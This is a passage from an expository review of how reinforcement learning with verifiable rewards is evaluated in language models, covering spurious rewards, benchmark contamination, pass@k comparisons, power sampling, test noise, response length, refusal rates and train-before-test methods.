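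The completion rate depends on how much of the question the prompt shows. Given the first 80%, Llama reproduced the rest exactly for 17.8% of MATH-500 questions and 10% of AIME 2025 questions. It can't have memorised AIME 2025, so some endings must be easy to guess. The completion rate is therefore most informative when the prompt leaves out much of the question and a second model provides a comparison.

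These results are strong evidence that MATH-500 was in the Qwen models' pretraining data. They don't show that memorisation caused the gains from random rewards, since a model that has memorised a question can still improve on it for another reason.

### New arithmetic problems

To test the cause, Wu and colleagues wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates problems no model could have seen. It combines numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into random expressions of one to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, then tested each trained model on 300 other problems of the same length.

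The answers often have many decimal places, so a reward for exact answers would almost never be given out. The researchers used a graded reward instead:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 10, an answer of 10.2 earns 0.89.

With this reward, the model improved steadily, and its typical answer became better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random and wrong-answer rewards led to unstable training with little or no improvement. Reversing the reward, so that worse answers scored higher, made performance collapse quickly. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards work on MATH-500 because they help the model retrieve memorised answers.

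The experiment supports that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because RandomCalculation's problems are not only new but also different in kind from those in MATH-500. They are long calculations that don't require interpreting a word problem or finding a clever method. If random rewards only make the model use the method it already uses most even more often, they would help on MATH-500, where that method works well, but might not help with a ten-step calculation involving long decimals. A fairer comparison would use new problems that resemble those in MATH-500.

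### Memory, habit or existing competence

Shao and colleagues argue that the effect of random rewards comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing habit of writing code in its answers. Before training, 65% of the model's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, although it had no way to run it. Responses with code were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for those without. (One of the paper's tables gives 35% for the second figure, but only 28% fits the overall score.) Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 96%.

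They also tried to stop the model from writing code. When a response had to contain a box but no Python to earn a reward, the gain from the box reward disappeared. However, the gain from rewarding wrong answers remained on MATH-500 even without Python, so writing code isn't the whole explanation. Writing code also doesn't help every model. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92% of its responses but was more accurate without it, and training with correct rewards made it write less code.

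The habit of writing Python may be hard to separate from memory of the benchmark problems. Wu and colleagues found that some of the Qwen models' answers to incomplete questions also contained Python code. If the pretraining data included benchmark problems with Python solutions, writing Python could be how the model recalls them. Shao and colleagues report some evidence against simple recall, since the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. But it stopped using code when they retold the same problems with a different story, so its method depended on familiar wording.

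Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with wrong-answer rewards, its perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH-500 but rose on the full text of questions and answers. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. The researchers traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20. When they restored part of those layers to its state before this training, accuracy on the questions they considered leaked fell from 98% to 86%.

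The weak point in Yan and colleagues' study is how they chose the leaked questions. They counted every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, but a change of format or method could also turn a wrong answer into a right one. When they retested the starting model, it scored 78% on the MATH-500 questions in this group, so for many of them the first wrong answer can't have reflected a lasting inability. They also treat Minerva Math as contaminated, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of its 272 questions in the test by Wu and colleagues.

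Another of their experiments gives a more cautious estimate. They trained a detector for signs of memorisation and weakened the suspected memory circuit only when the detector found them. This changed 19 of 128 newly correct MATH-500 answers back to wrong ones, and none on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. This is direct evidence that about 15% of the newly correct MATH-500 answers depended on the suspected circuit. The true share could be higher, since the intervention may not block every route to a memorised answer.

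*Mirage or Method?*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), offers a third explanation, that random rewards help when a model is already good at a task, as measured by pass@k, whether or not it has seen the questions. The main example is Operation, part of the reasoning benchmark KOR-Bench. Qwen2.5-7B couldn't complete a single Operation question, even when given the first 80% of its text, yet random rewards raised the model's score from 27.2% to 53.6%.

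This is good evidence that contamination isn't necessary. But a high pass@k can also mean that the model reaches the right answer and only sometimes writes it where the extractor can read it. Rewarding format alone raised the same score by 10 points, so some of the 26-point gain may come from better formatting.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* also argues that contamination doesn't explain the gains from random rewards, citing tests on a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Random rewards without clipping raised the model's MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% before training became unstable. However, the paper reports signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1. The result shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen models, but it doesn't rule out memorisation as the cause.

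### Random rewards on problems that can't have leaked

The strongest evidence against a pure memory explanation comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its development, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. The table shows the average gains, in points, after 500 steps.

| Point in development | Score before | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
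|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Start of mid-training | 13.5% | | +26.8 |

Mid-training is a later stage with more carefully selected and task-focused data. The 26.8-point average covers eight runs with very different results. Four ended between 59% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged between about 8% and 17%, close to where they started. The effect also appeared and disappeared during mid-training. Across 12 saved copies, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

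Mao and colleagues also tested whether response quality explains the difference between models. They gave the last pretraining copy and the first mid-training copy the same stored responses with the same random rewards. The later copy gained 4.5 points against the earlier copy's 0.6 with one set of responses, and 13.7 against 2.9 with the other. The difference must therefore depend partly on the model itself, not only on how many correct responses happen to be rewarded.

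In a further experiment, the researchers replaced each mathematics question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer after four hash signs. A mid-training copy's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

A model can't learn arithmetic from random tokens, so the successful runs must have brought out an ability the model already had. That ability may have been quite simple, such as following the instruction, reasoning before answering and ending with a number in the right place. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism could be superficial. Scoring that is lenient about format would help show how much of the improvement comes from better formatting.

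As of late 2026, no single explanation covers all these results. Contamination of MATH-500 is well established for Qwen2.5 models and probably accounts for some of their gains, but it can't explain gains on newly generated problems. Clipping may strengthen existing tendencies, but gains also occur without it. In each successful case, the model seems to have already been able to do better than its starting score suggested. That ability may be remembering an answer, choosing a good method or finishing a response properly, depending on the model and the test.

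### Contamination outside the training domain

Checking the RLVR training data for test questions isn't enough to support a claim of transfer. If a developer trains a model only on newly generated logic puzzles and then tests it on MATH-500, the RLVR data contain none of the test questions, but the model may have read them during pretraining.

Training on puzzles could then improve the score by making recall more reliable. Suppose a model has memorised 40 of the 100 questions in a test and, before training, retrieves the right answer to these in half of its attempts, which gives it 20 points. If training makes its responses more consistent, so that it retrieves the answer 90% of the time, it gets 36 points. This 16-point gain would look like transfer from logic to mathematics, although the model's reasoning hadn't changed.

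This possibility affects several of the single-domain training experiments, including the large MATH-500 gains that Yang and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B-Base. Wu and colleagues report that Qwen3 models show signs of memorisation similar to those in Qwen2.5, and Yan and colleagues found the same in Qwen3-8B. Nobody knows how much of those gains is recall, which is another reason not to rely on MATH-500 as a test of transfer for these models.

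In a random-reward control, the developer trains a second copy of the model on the same puzzles with random rewards and gives both copies the held-out test. If both improve equally, the gain didn't depend on learning to solve the puzzles. *Mirage or Method?* includes a comparison of this kind, using models trained on SynLogic, a collection of 35 kinds of generated puzzle, and tested on other logic benchmarks.

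| Model | Held-out test | Before | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | KOR-Bench Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KOR-Bench Counterfactual | 17.2% | 30.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KOR-Bench Logic | 8.0% | 6.8% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BBH | 45.2% | 32.7% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | KOR-Bench Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BBH | 38.6% | 32.1% | 49.1% |

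On Operation, random rewards gave each model about half the gain that correct rewards did. On KOR-Bench Logic, Qwen2.5-7B gained 38 points with correct rewards and nothing with random ones, so correct feedback clearly mattered. This is better evidence of transfer than the Operation result, though the training and test tasks are both logic puzzles and some of the gain could still come from learning the answer format.

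If random rewards damage a model, subtracting the control's change in score makes training with correct rewards look better than it was. On BBH, a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks, Qwen2.5-7B gained 17.5 points with correct rewards and lost 12.5 with random ones. The difference is 30 points, but a user mostly cares about the 17.5-point gain.

### What these tests miss

A random-reward control can miss gains from better formatting. Ordinary RLVR teaches the required answer format, but random rewards don't favour that format. A model could therefore gain 20 points from better formatting under correct rewards but nothing in the control, and the whole gain would look as if it required correct reasoning. A run that rewards only the format can detect such gains.

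Chance is also a problem, because with results as variable as those from OLMo-2, a single control run could show a gain of 60 points or none. Researchers need several runs, and they shouldn't use test scores to choose the best run or decide when to stop. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, but choosing runs by their scores would introduce that information. Their average scores are a fairer comparison for a control than their highest scores, which show what is possible for a model.

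Correct rewards may teach a skill even when the random-reward control also shows a clear gain. Both kinds of training may bring out the same habit at first, and correct rewards may then add the skill. A gain that appears only with correct rewards could still come from abilities the model already had. At the end of pretraining, OLMo-2 gained about 80 points on simple arithmetic from correct rewards, but much of that could be elicitation that needed better guidance than random rewards provide.

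The partial-prompt test looks for exact wording, so it can miss a model that read a paraphrase or translation of a question, or that remembers the answer but not the text. A completion rate of zero makes word-for-word memorisation unlikely, but it does not prove that the model never saw the problem. Tests of the answer alone catch some of the cases this test misses, but they also count lucky guesses as memorisation. Llama, for example, got one AIME 2025 question right from an incomplete prompt, even though its reasoning was faulty.

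Searching the pretraining data would be more direct, but the developers of many popular models, including Qwen, don't publish that data. OLMo's developers do, which makes its models useful for this research even though they are less capable. With public data, researchers can look for paraphrases and similar problems as well as exact copies, though they still have to judge what counts as similar.

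New questions avoid the need to search, but only for a while. AIME 2025 was a clean test for models trained before it took place, but the training data of a model trained in 2026 may include its questions and many published solutions. Benchmarks of this kind need to be replaced regularly, and each comparison needs to include the dates of the questions and the model's training data.

Generated questions stay useful as tests for longer because a program can produce new ones after training. They rule out memorised answers, but the model may still know the type of question. A model that has practised thousands of school word problems can solve a new one by following a known procedure. This may be why OLMo-2 responded to random rewards only after mid-training had begun. Solving a new question of a familiar type is therefore weaker evidence of transfer in planning than solving one that requires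 an unfamiliar sequence of steps.

Researchers can test whether a model has memorised benchmark questions by comparing its scores on the originals and on rewritten versions. They can change the numbers, retell the problem with another story, or alter a condition so that the usual method no longer works. If an RL model improves on the originals but not on equally difficult versions with new numbers, the gain probably comes from recall. If it also improves on the versions with new numbers but not on those that require a different method, it has probably become better at applying a familiar procedure.

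## Giving both models the same samples, length and practice

An RL model can also look better than it is if evaluators test it under easier conditions. It may have had more tries at each question, a longer output limit, or more practice with that kind of test. Some ways of equalising these conditions also remove part of the skill that researchers want to measure.

### The same number of tries

If a model has a 20% chance of answering each question in a test correctly, its pass@1 is 20%. If its samples are independent, its pass@8 is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. An evaluator who gave the RL model eight tries and the starting model one would report a gain of 63 percentage points even if the two models were identical. The size of this error depends on how the correct answers are spread across questions. If both models always solved the same fifth of the questions and never solved the rest, pass@1 and pass@8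 would both be 20% and the error would be zero.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared released RL models with their starting models, using the same prompts, temperature and limit of 16,384 tokens. They gave both models the same number of samples, k, and increased it into the hundreds. The RL models led at k = 1. With tens or hundreds of samples, the starting models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, code and questions about images. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32B starting model led by about nine points at k = 128.

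The same shift appeared when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. These are its scores on 821 other problems from the same collection:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes the starting model's existing solutions more likely and loses some of the rare ones. On AIME 2024, the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. The RL model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a sample of coding problems, however, the RL model solved one that its starting model did not.

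Part of the RL models' lead at k = 1 probably comes from better answer formatting. Yue and colleagues note that pretrained models often gave badly formatted answers. With 256 samples, a model needs to format a correct answer properly only once, so comparisons at large k are much less sensitive to the answer extractor.

All of these tests were in the same field as the training. Even MATH-500, which Yue and colleagues call out-of-domain for the model in the table, is another mathematics test. Their results concern whether RLVR teaches new skills, not whether its effects extend to other fields. If RLVR only made a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, it might do the same in law or medicine, and that would still be transfer.

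### Lucky guesses, longer training and help from a teacher

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random 1,024 times has a 64% chance of hitting the right answer to a given question, so a high pass@k doesn't prove that a model can reason its way to the answer. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the correct responses to the hardest questions each model had solved. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six and four of six. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the starting models' success, though the AIME check covered few questions.

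In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that pass@k is still the wrong measure. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. An 8B language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. On this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B scored higher than its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B, at every k up to 1,024.

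They also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. If correct reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than faulty reasoning does, then with large groups of responses GRPO favours it on average:

average advantage of correct reasoning = (1 − p)(a − b) / σ

average advantage of faulty reasoning = −p(a − b) / σ

Here p is the share of responses with correct reasoning, a is the chance of a correct answer after correct reasoning, b is the chance of a correct answer after faulty reasoning, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 0.4, a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the average is +0.72 for correct reasoning and −0.48 for faulty reasoning. Correct reasoning should therefore become more common on the training problems.

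That is compatible with what Yue and colleagues claim, because reasoning that becomes more common may have been available from the start. The formula also doesn't predict what happens in other domains. The measured lead at large k is a more serious challenge to their view, but it depends on the judge. DeepSeek-AI trained that judge on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it may be more likely to accept solutions written in the style of RL models.

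Another reply is that most training runs are too short. Tu and colleagues cite a long training run from the ProRL project (2025) as having reached new solutions. The project limited the model's drift from a reference model, reset the training periodically and reported the largest gains where the starting model had struggled. But length can't be the whole explanation, since pass@256 kept falling as Yue and colleagues trained for longer.

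Ordinary training might not reach new solutions because GRPO provides no training signal on a problem when every sampled answer is wrong. To address this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained models in three rounds. In each round, they used up to 256 samples per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve, fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then continued with GRPO. Across five starting models, mean pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 points with this method and fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR.

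That gain may have depended on the teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at every k they tested, so imitation can add solutions without RL. The result of −0.5 points for ordinary RLVR is more relevant to what RLVR teaches by itself, and it agrees with the original finding.

A later experiment suggests that equal scores at large k don't necessarily mean RL added nothing. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, then had the starting model and the RL model write answers together. The starting model wrote most of the text, but the system used the RL model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was about 4% of the time. The table shows pass@k on 120 AIME questions.

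| k | Starting model | RL model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The starting model caught up with the RL model at k = 256, but the combined system scored 6.1 points higher than the RL model there, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the starting model was about as large, but the interval for that lead just includes zero. The RL model's choices were evidently useful even though its own answers had become less varied. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that RL created new solutions, because the combined system generates text differently from either model alone and 256 samples can't reveal everything a model might write.

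### Better sampling without training

If RLVR mostly makes a model's better answers more likely, a better way of sampling from the starting model might achieve the same. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power (4 in their case) and samples in proportion to the result. This makes likely responses much more likely and almost eliminates unlikely ones.

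Unlike power sampling, lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution one token at a time, without accounting for what follows. Suppose one start to a solution has one continuation with a 44% probability, and another has two continuations with 28% each. With a power of 2, power sampling chooses the first start 55% of the time, because 0.44² is larger than 0.28² + 0.28². Sampling at the equivalent low temperature chooses it only 38% of the time, because it compares 0.44² with 0.56², the square of the second start's total probability. Karan and Du describe this difference as a built-in bias in power sampling towards planning for likely future tokens.

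No computer can list every possible response, so the algorithm approximates. It generates a block of text, picks a random point in the text so far, rewrites everything after that point, and keeps or rejects the new version based on how likely each version is under the model. It attempts ten rewrites per block. The algorithm needs no answer key or training, but it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

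Karan and Du compared the results with those of a model trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. HumanEval and GPQA-Diamond test code and science, so the GRPO column in those rows gives the scores that a study of transfer would report.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
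| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA-Diamond | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GPQA-Diamond | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with GRPO raised its HumanEval score by 21 points, but lowering the temperature of the untrained model raised it by 18, and power sampling raised it by more than the training did. Power sampling also almost matched GRPO on GPQA-Diamond, and slightly beat it on the open-ended requests in AlpacaEval 2 for all three models in the study. Researchers who compared the RL model only with ordinary sampling would therefore have credited mathematics training with gains that a change in sampling can produce without it.

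Some of these comparisons favour power sampling too much. GRPO barely improved Phi-3.5-mini on MATH-500 and lowered its HumanEval score, so power sampling's 60-point lead on HumanEval is over a training run that went badly. The starting scores are also doubtful. Qwen2.5-7B, the third model, has the same starting scores as Qwen2.5-Math-7B on HumanEval and GPQA-Diamond, which may be a copying error. Li and colleagues measured 70.1% on HumanEval for the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, more than Karan and Du report for it with either power sampling (62.2%) or GRPO (56.1%).

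Power sampling worked much less well on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ordinary sampling at a fairly low temperature, using three starting models. Power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500, but the RL models were still about 10 points ahead. On AIME it gave no consistent gain. For Qwen3-4B-Base, it increased the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12% to 22%, and more responses got stuck in repetition. The method may need more steps to work on such long responses, so these results are evidence against the algorithm as tested but don't rule out other ways of sharpening a model's output.

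Power sampling is a useful baseline because it learns nothing from the training domain. If it matches the RL model on a held-out test, the gain is probably elicitation. If it doesn't, the RL model may have learned something more, or the sampler may have failed to find the base model's better answers. Running time is less of an obstacle than it was, since *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

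### Thirty questions

A test of 30 questions stays noisy however many samples an evaluator takes, and a formula shows by how much. If p is a model's chance of solving a question, N the number of questions and k the number of samples for each, then

(standard error)² = (variance of p between questions) / N + (average of p(1 − p)) / (N × k)

More samples shrink only the second term. Suppose a model always solves half of all possible AIME questions and never solves the others. Its accuracy on a random set of 30 questions has a standard error of √(0.25 / 30), or about 9 points. If its chances of solving each question were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error from the choice of questions would still be about 5 points.

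Comparing two models on the same questions is somewhat more precise because luck that affects both equally cancels out. The precision then depends on how much the improvement varies between questions. If its standard deviation is 30 points, the average gain on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 has a standard error of 5.5 points. A gain of 7 points on that test alone is therefore weak evidence, even if it was measured with many samples.

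Hochlehnert and colleagues found that published AIME 2024 scores used token limits ranging from 3,000 to 32,768. When they retested models under common conditions, RL gave little or no statistically significant gain on models already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. RL helped purely pretrained models more, but they often still scored below the developer's own instruction-tuned version. SFT gave steadier gains, but only in mathematics, so this doesn't contradict the finding by Huan and colleagues that SFT can harm performance in other fields.

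Tu and colleagues also retested released models, using 32 samples per question and the same grading program and family of prompts for every model. The table compares the new AIME 2024 scores with the published ones.

| RL model | Published score | Standardised score | Starting model, standardised | Standardised gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 30.9% | 31.2% | −0.2 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 31.5% | 31.2% | +0.3 |
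| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 38.5% | 31.2% | +7.4 |
| ProRL's 1.5B model | 48.1% | 45.6% | 31.2% | +14.5 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0% | 51.6% | 15.6% | +35.9 |

The gains of Open-RS3 and STILL-3 disappear, but the other three models' gains remain. DeepScaleR's gain also looks real because it improved on all six mathematics benchmarks in the comparison, by 4 to 8 points each. Hochlehnert and colleagues judged improvements on AIME 2024 against the spread of single runs, which is too strict a test when averages over many runs and several benchmarks agree.

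Standardising doesn't always lower a score. On AMC 2023, another competition, ProRL's model scored 85.7% in the standardised test and 79.3% in its developers' own test. Some of the differences also arise because papers use different measures, and even the standardised scores may not all have been measured the same way. Oat-Zero-7B, an RL model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 26.67% on AIME 2024 and 6.67% on AIME 2025, which are exactly eight and two questions out of 30. An average over 32 samples would rarely produce whole numbers of questions, so these scores probably come from single runs.

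### Longer answers as extra computation

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and each new token can use what the model has already written. A longer answer therefore gives the model more computation and more room for intermediate results. RLVR can make answers longer or shorter, as these figures from Tu and colleagues show. The lengths are medians on AIME 2024.

| Starting model | RL model | Length before | Length after | Score before | Score after |
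|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 1,165 | 6,627 | 15.6% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero-7B | 1,201 | 1,032 | 15.6% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 16,363 | 9,780 | 31.2% | 38.5% |

Extra computation could explain much of DAPO-Qwen-32B's gain but not DeepScaleR's, because DeepScaleR writes less than its starting model. However, a limit of 12,000 tokens would cut off more than half of the starting model's responses but fewer than half of DeepScaleR's, so part of DeepScaleR's gain would come from its shorter responses finishing within the limit.

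An equal token limit is the simplest control, but models with the same limit can still write different amounts. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, both models had a limit of 8,192 tokens, but the starting model used an average of 3,248 and the RL model used 6,504.

An evaluator can learn more by plotting each model's accuracy against the token limit. This can be done by storing responses written under a generous limit, then counting how many correct answers the model had finished within each smaller limit. If the RL model's curve is higher at every limit, the model uses its tokens better. If the curves coincide but the RL model's continues to higher token counts, the gain comes from writing more.

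A starting model that stops after a thousand tokens has no long responses to put on such a curve. An evaluator can spend the rest of its budget on more attempts, but several short attempts are not always equivalent to one long one. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, explain the difference by separating two steps, finding a workable strategy and carrying it out. They divide the token budget into equal blocks. The chance of success within K blocks is then

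success(K) = sum over k from 1 to K of [chance of first finding a strategy in block k × chance of completing it in the K − k + 1 blocks from k onwards]

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding a strategy in each block. Once it finds one, it completes it in the same block half the time and in the next block otherwise. Eight separate one-block attempts would succeed at least once 34% of the time, while a single eight-block attempt would succeed 55% of the time. If the model always completed the strategy in the block where it found it, both approaches would succeed 57% of the time.

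The researchers tested the idea on 57 olympiad problems with blocks of 200,000 tokens. When they gave GPT-5.5 a short sketch of a strategy, it completed the proof within one block in 162 of 171 trials, so longer attempts mainly gave it more chances to find a strategy. Claude Opus 4.8 kept benefiting from more tokens to carry out its strategies. These results show that matching total tokens with many short attempts can put some models at a disadvantage, though neither result compares a model before and after RLVR.

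Forced continuation is a more direct control. The evaluator makes the starting model keep writing, usually by inserting a word such as "Wait" that often precedes checking. Zhang and colleagues tried several versions on AIME. Their RL model used "Wait" 5.7 times per response and the starting model 0.3 times. Forcing the starting model to write "Wait" in place of certain section headings lowered its accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Inserting the word wherever it was among the five most likely next tokens lowered accuracy to 6.3%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong.

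Always inserting a word at the same kind of place can interrupt reasoning that was going well, so these failures don't prove that extra computation is useless. They do show that the RL model's advantage doesn't come simply from using such words more often. Making the starting model begin with "Alright", as the RL model did, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, an increase about a third as large as the one from RL. This effect is uncertain, because the starting model's own score varied by about two points between runs and the longer opening "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%.

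### Is thinking longer part of what transfers?

Response length is arguably a confound. Suppose a model trained on mathematics does better than its starting model on legal questions only because it writes three times as much, and the starting model does equally well when prompted to write that much. The training then had the same effect as a better prompt, and didn't teach the model a way of planning that works in law. Anyone comparing the two models' abilities should give both the same amount of computation.

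The opposite argument is that knowing when to continue is itself a skill. A person who has learned to check calculations and then starts checking contracts has transferred a habit. Checking takes time, so an equal time limit would hide that transfer. The poor results of forced continuation support this view, because the starting model didn't benefit when researchers chose where it paused.

Both arguments are right, but about different quantities. The gain when each model answers at its usual length, under a generous limit, measures everything that training changed. The gain at equal length measures how much better the trained model uses a given number of tokens. If the first gain is much larger than the second, the model improved mainly by writing more, which leaves open whether it writes more where that helps. If its answers grow by the same factor on easy and hard questions, it has probably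 learned to be long-winded. If they grow mainly on questions that the starting model got wrong, and those answers improve, a habit of checking has more likely transferred, though that habit need not involve planning.

### Declining fewer questions

Models that have learned to reason at length also tend to answer questions that their starting models would have declined. Most benchmarks give zero for both a missing answer and a wrong one, so answering every question can't lower the score. Suppose the starting model declines 300 of a test's 1,000 questions and gets 40% of the rest right, for a score of 28%. If training makes it attempt those 300 and get 10% of them right, its score rises to 31%, although it hasn't improved on any question it attempted before. Its wrong answers rise from 420 to 690.

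Tu and colleagues separated the two effects on a test of factual knowledge. They counted unattempted questions and compared accuracy only on questions that all models of the same size had attempted.

| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (SFT) | 102 | 10.5% |
| RL-Reasoning-14B | 103 | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% |
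| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (SFT) | 76 | 17.5% |
| RL-Reasoning-32B | 63 | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% |

At 14B, the number of unattempted questions fell by about a thousand, while accuracy on shared questions dropped slightly. But the number had already fallen in the SFT model, and the RL model's count is practically the same. The tendency to answer everything therefore seems to come from training on long reasoning, not specifically from RL. The 14B models also became more overconfident, as the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy grew from 0.60 to 0.68.

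DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, was seven points more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 on the shared questions, and its confidence was better calibrated, so fewer refusals can evidently accompany better answers. DeepSeek-R1's training also included SFT, so RL may not account for all of the improvement.

Accuracy on shared questions is an imperfect control. The starting model probably attempted the easier questions, so the measure leaves out those where better reasoning might matter most. Tu and colleagues also counted a question as unattempted whenever they could not extract an answer, so some of the 1,136 may have been answered in an unexpected format.

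### Practice before the test

Even with equal samples and length, an RL model trained on mathematics still has an advantage on a mathematics test, because it has spent thousands of steps answering questions like the test questions, and its starting model may never have practised them. Train-before-test removes this advantage by giving every model the same practice first. Earlier versions used SFT, but the result then depended on whose solutions the models imitated. In one comparison, the choice of training data changed a model's MATH-500 score by more than 16 points.

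Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, replaced SFT with two stages of RL. In the first, the model practises on a single question with a known answer, mainly to learn what the task requires. In the second, it practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. It writes 32 responses to each question and earns a reward for each response that agrees with the most common answer. The evaluator measures the model's accuracy after both stages. Using a different question in the first stage changed the MATH-500 score by less than one point.

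Both stages can matter. On a benchmark of clinical cases, a small model that skipped the first stage learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because the second stage rewarded only agreement. On the same benchmark, practice with both stages raised Gemma-3-1B's score from 21.9% to 42.3% and MedGemma-3-4B's from 69.4% to 86%. Low scores outside mathematics can therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the task as much as missing knowledge.

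In mathematics, Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with models that other groups had trained from it by RL or SFT. In published scores, the trained models led by an average of 27 points. After every model had practised, the gap almost vanished, and the starting model beat several of the trained ones. Similarly, the RL version of a Llama model led by 49.4 points on MATH-500 in published scores but by 5.8 points after practice. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained to imitate a much stronger model, kept a clear lead.

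Part of the 27-point gap came from how the models were tested. The scores before practice came from papers that used different prompts and settings, while Wang and Heckel measured the scores after practice under common conditions. The Llama model's published starting score on MATH-500 was 0.6%, which suggests that the evaluation missed nearly all of its correct answers. Testing all the models under the same conditions before practice would show how much of the gap came from measurement.

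Memorising the test questions is an unlikely explanation. In a separate check, the models practised on half of MATH-500 and scored nearly the same on that half as on the other. The limit of 3,072 tokens is a bigger concern. In tests by Tu and colleagues, the 7B version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill typically wrote more than 13,000 tokens on AIME 2024. The limit probably lowered the scores of such models, so their lead may be larger than it appears. It would hardly have affected Oat-Zero, which writes about a thousand tokens.

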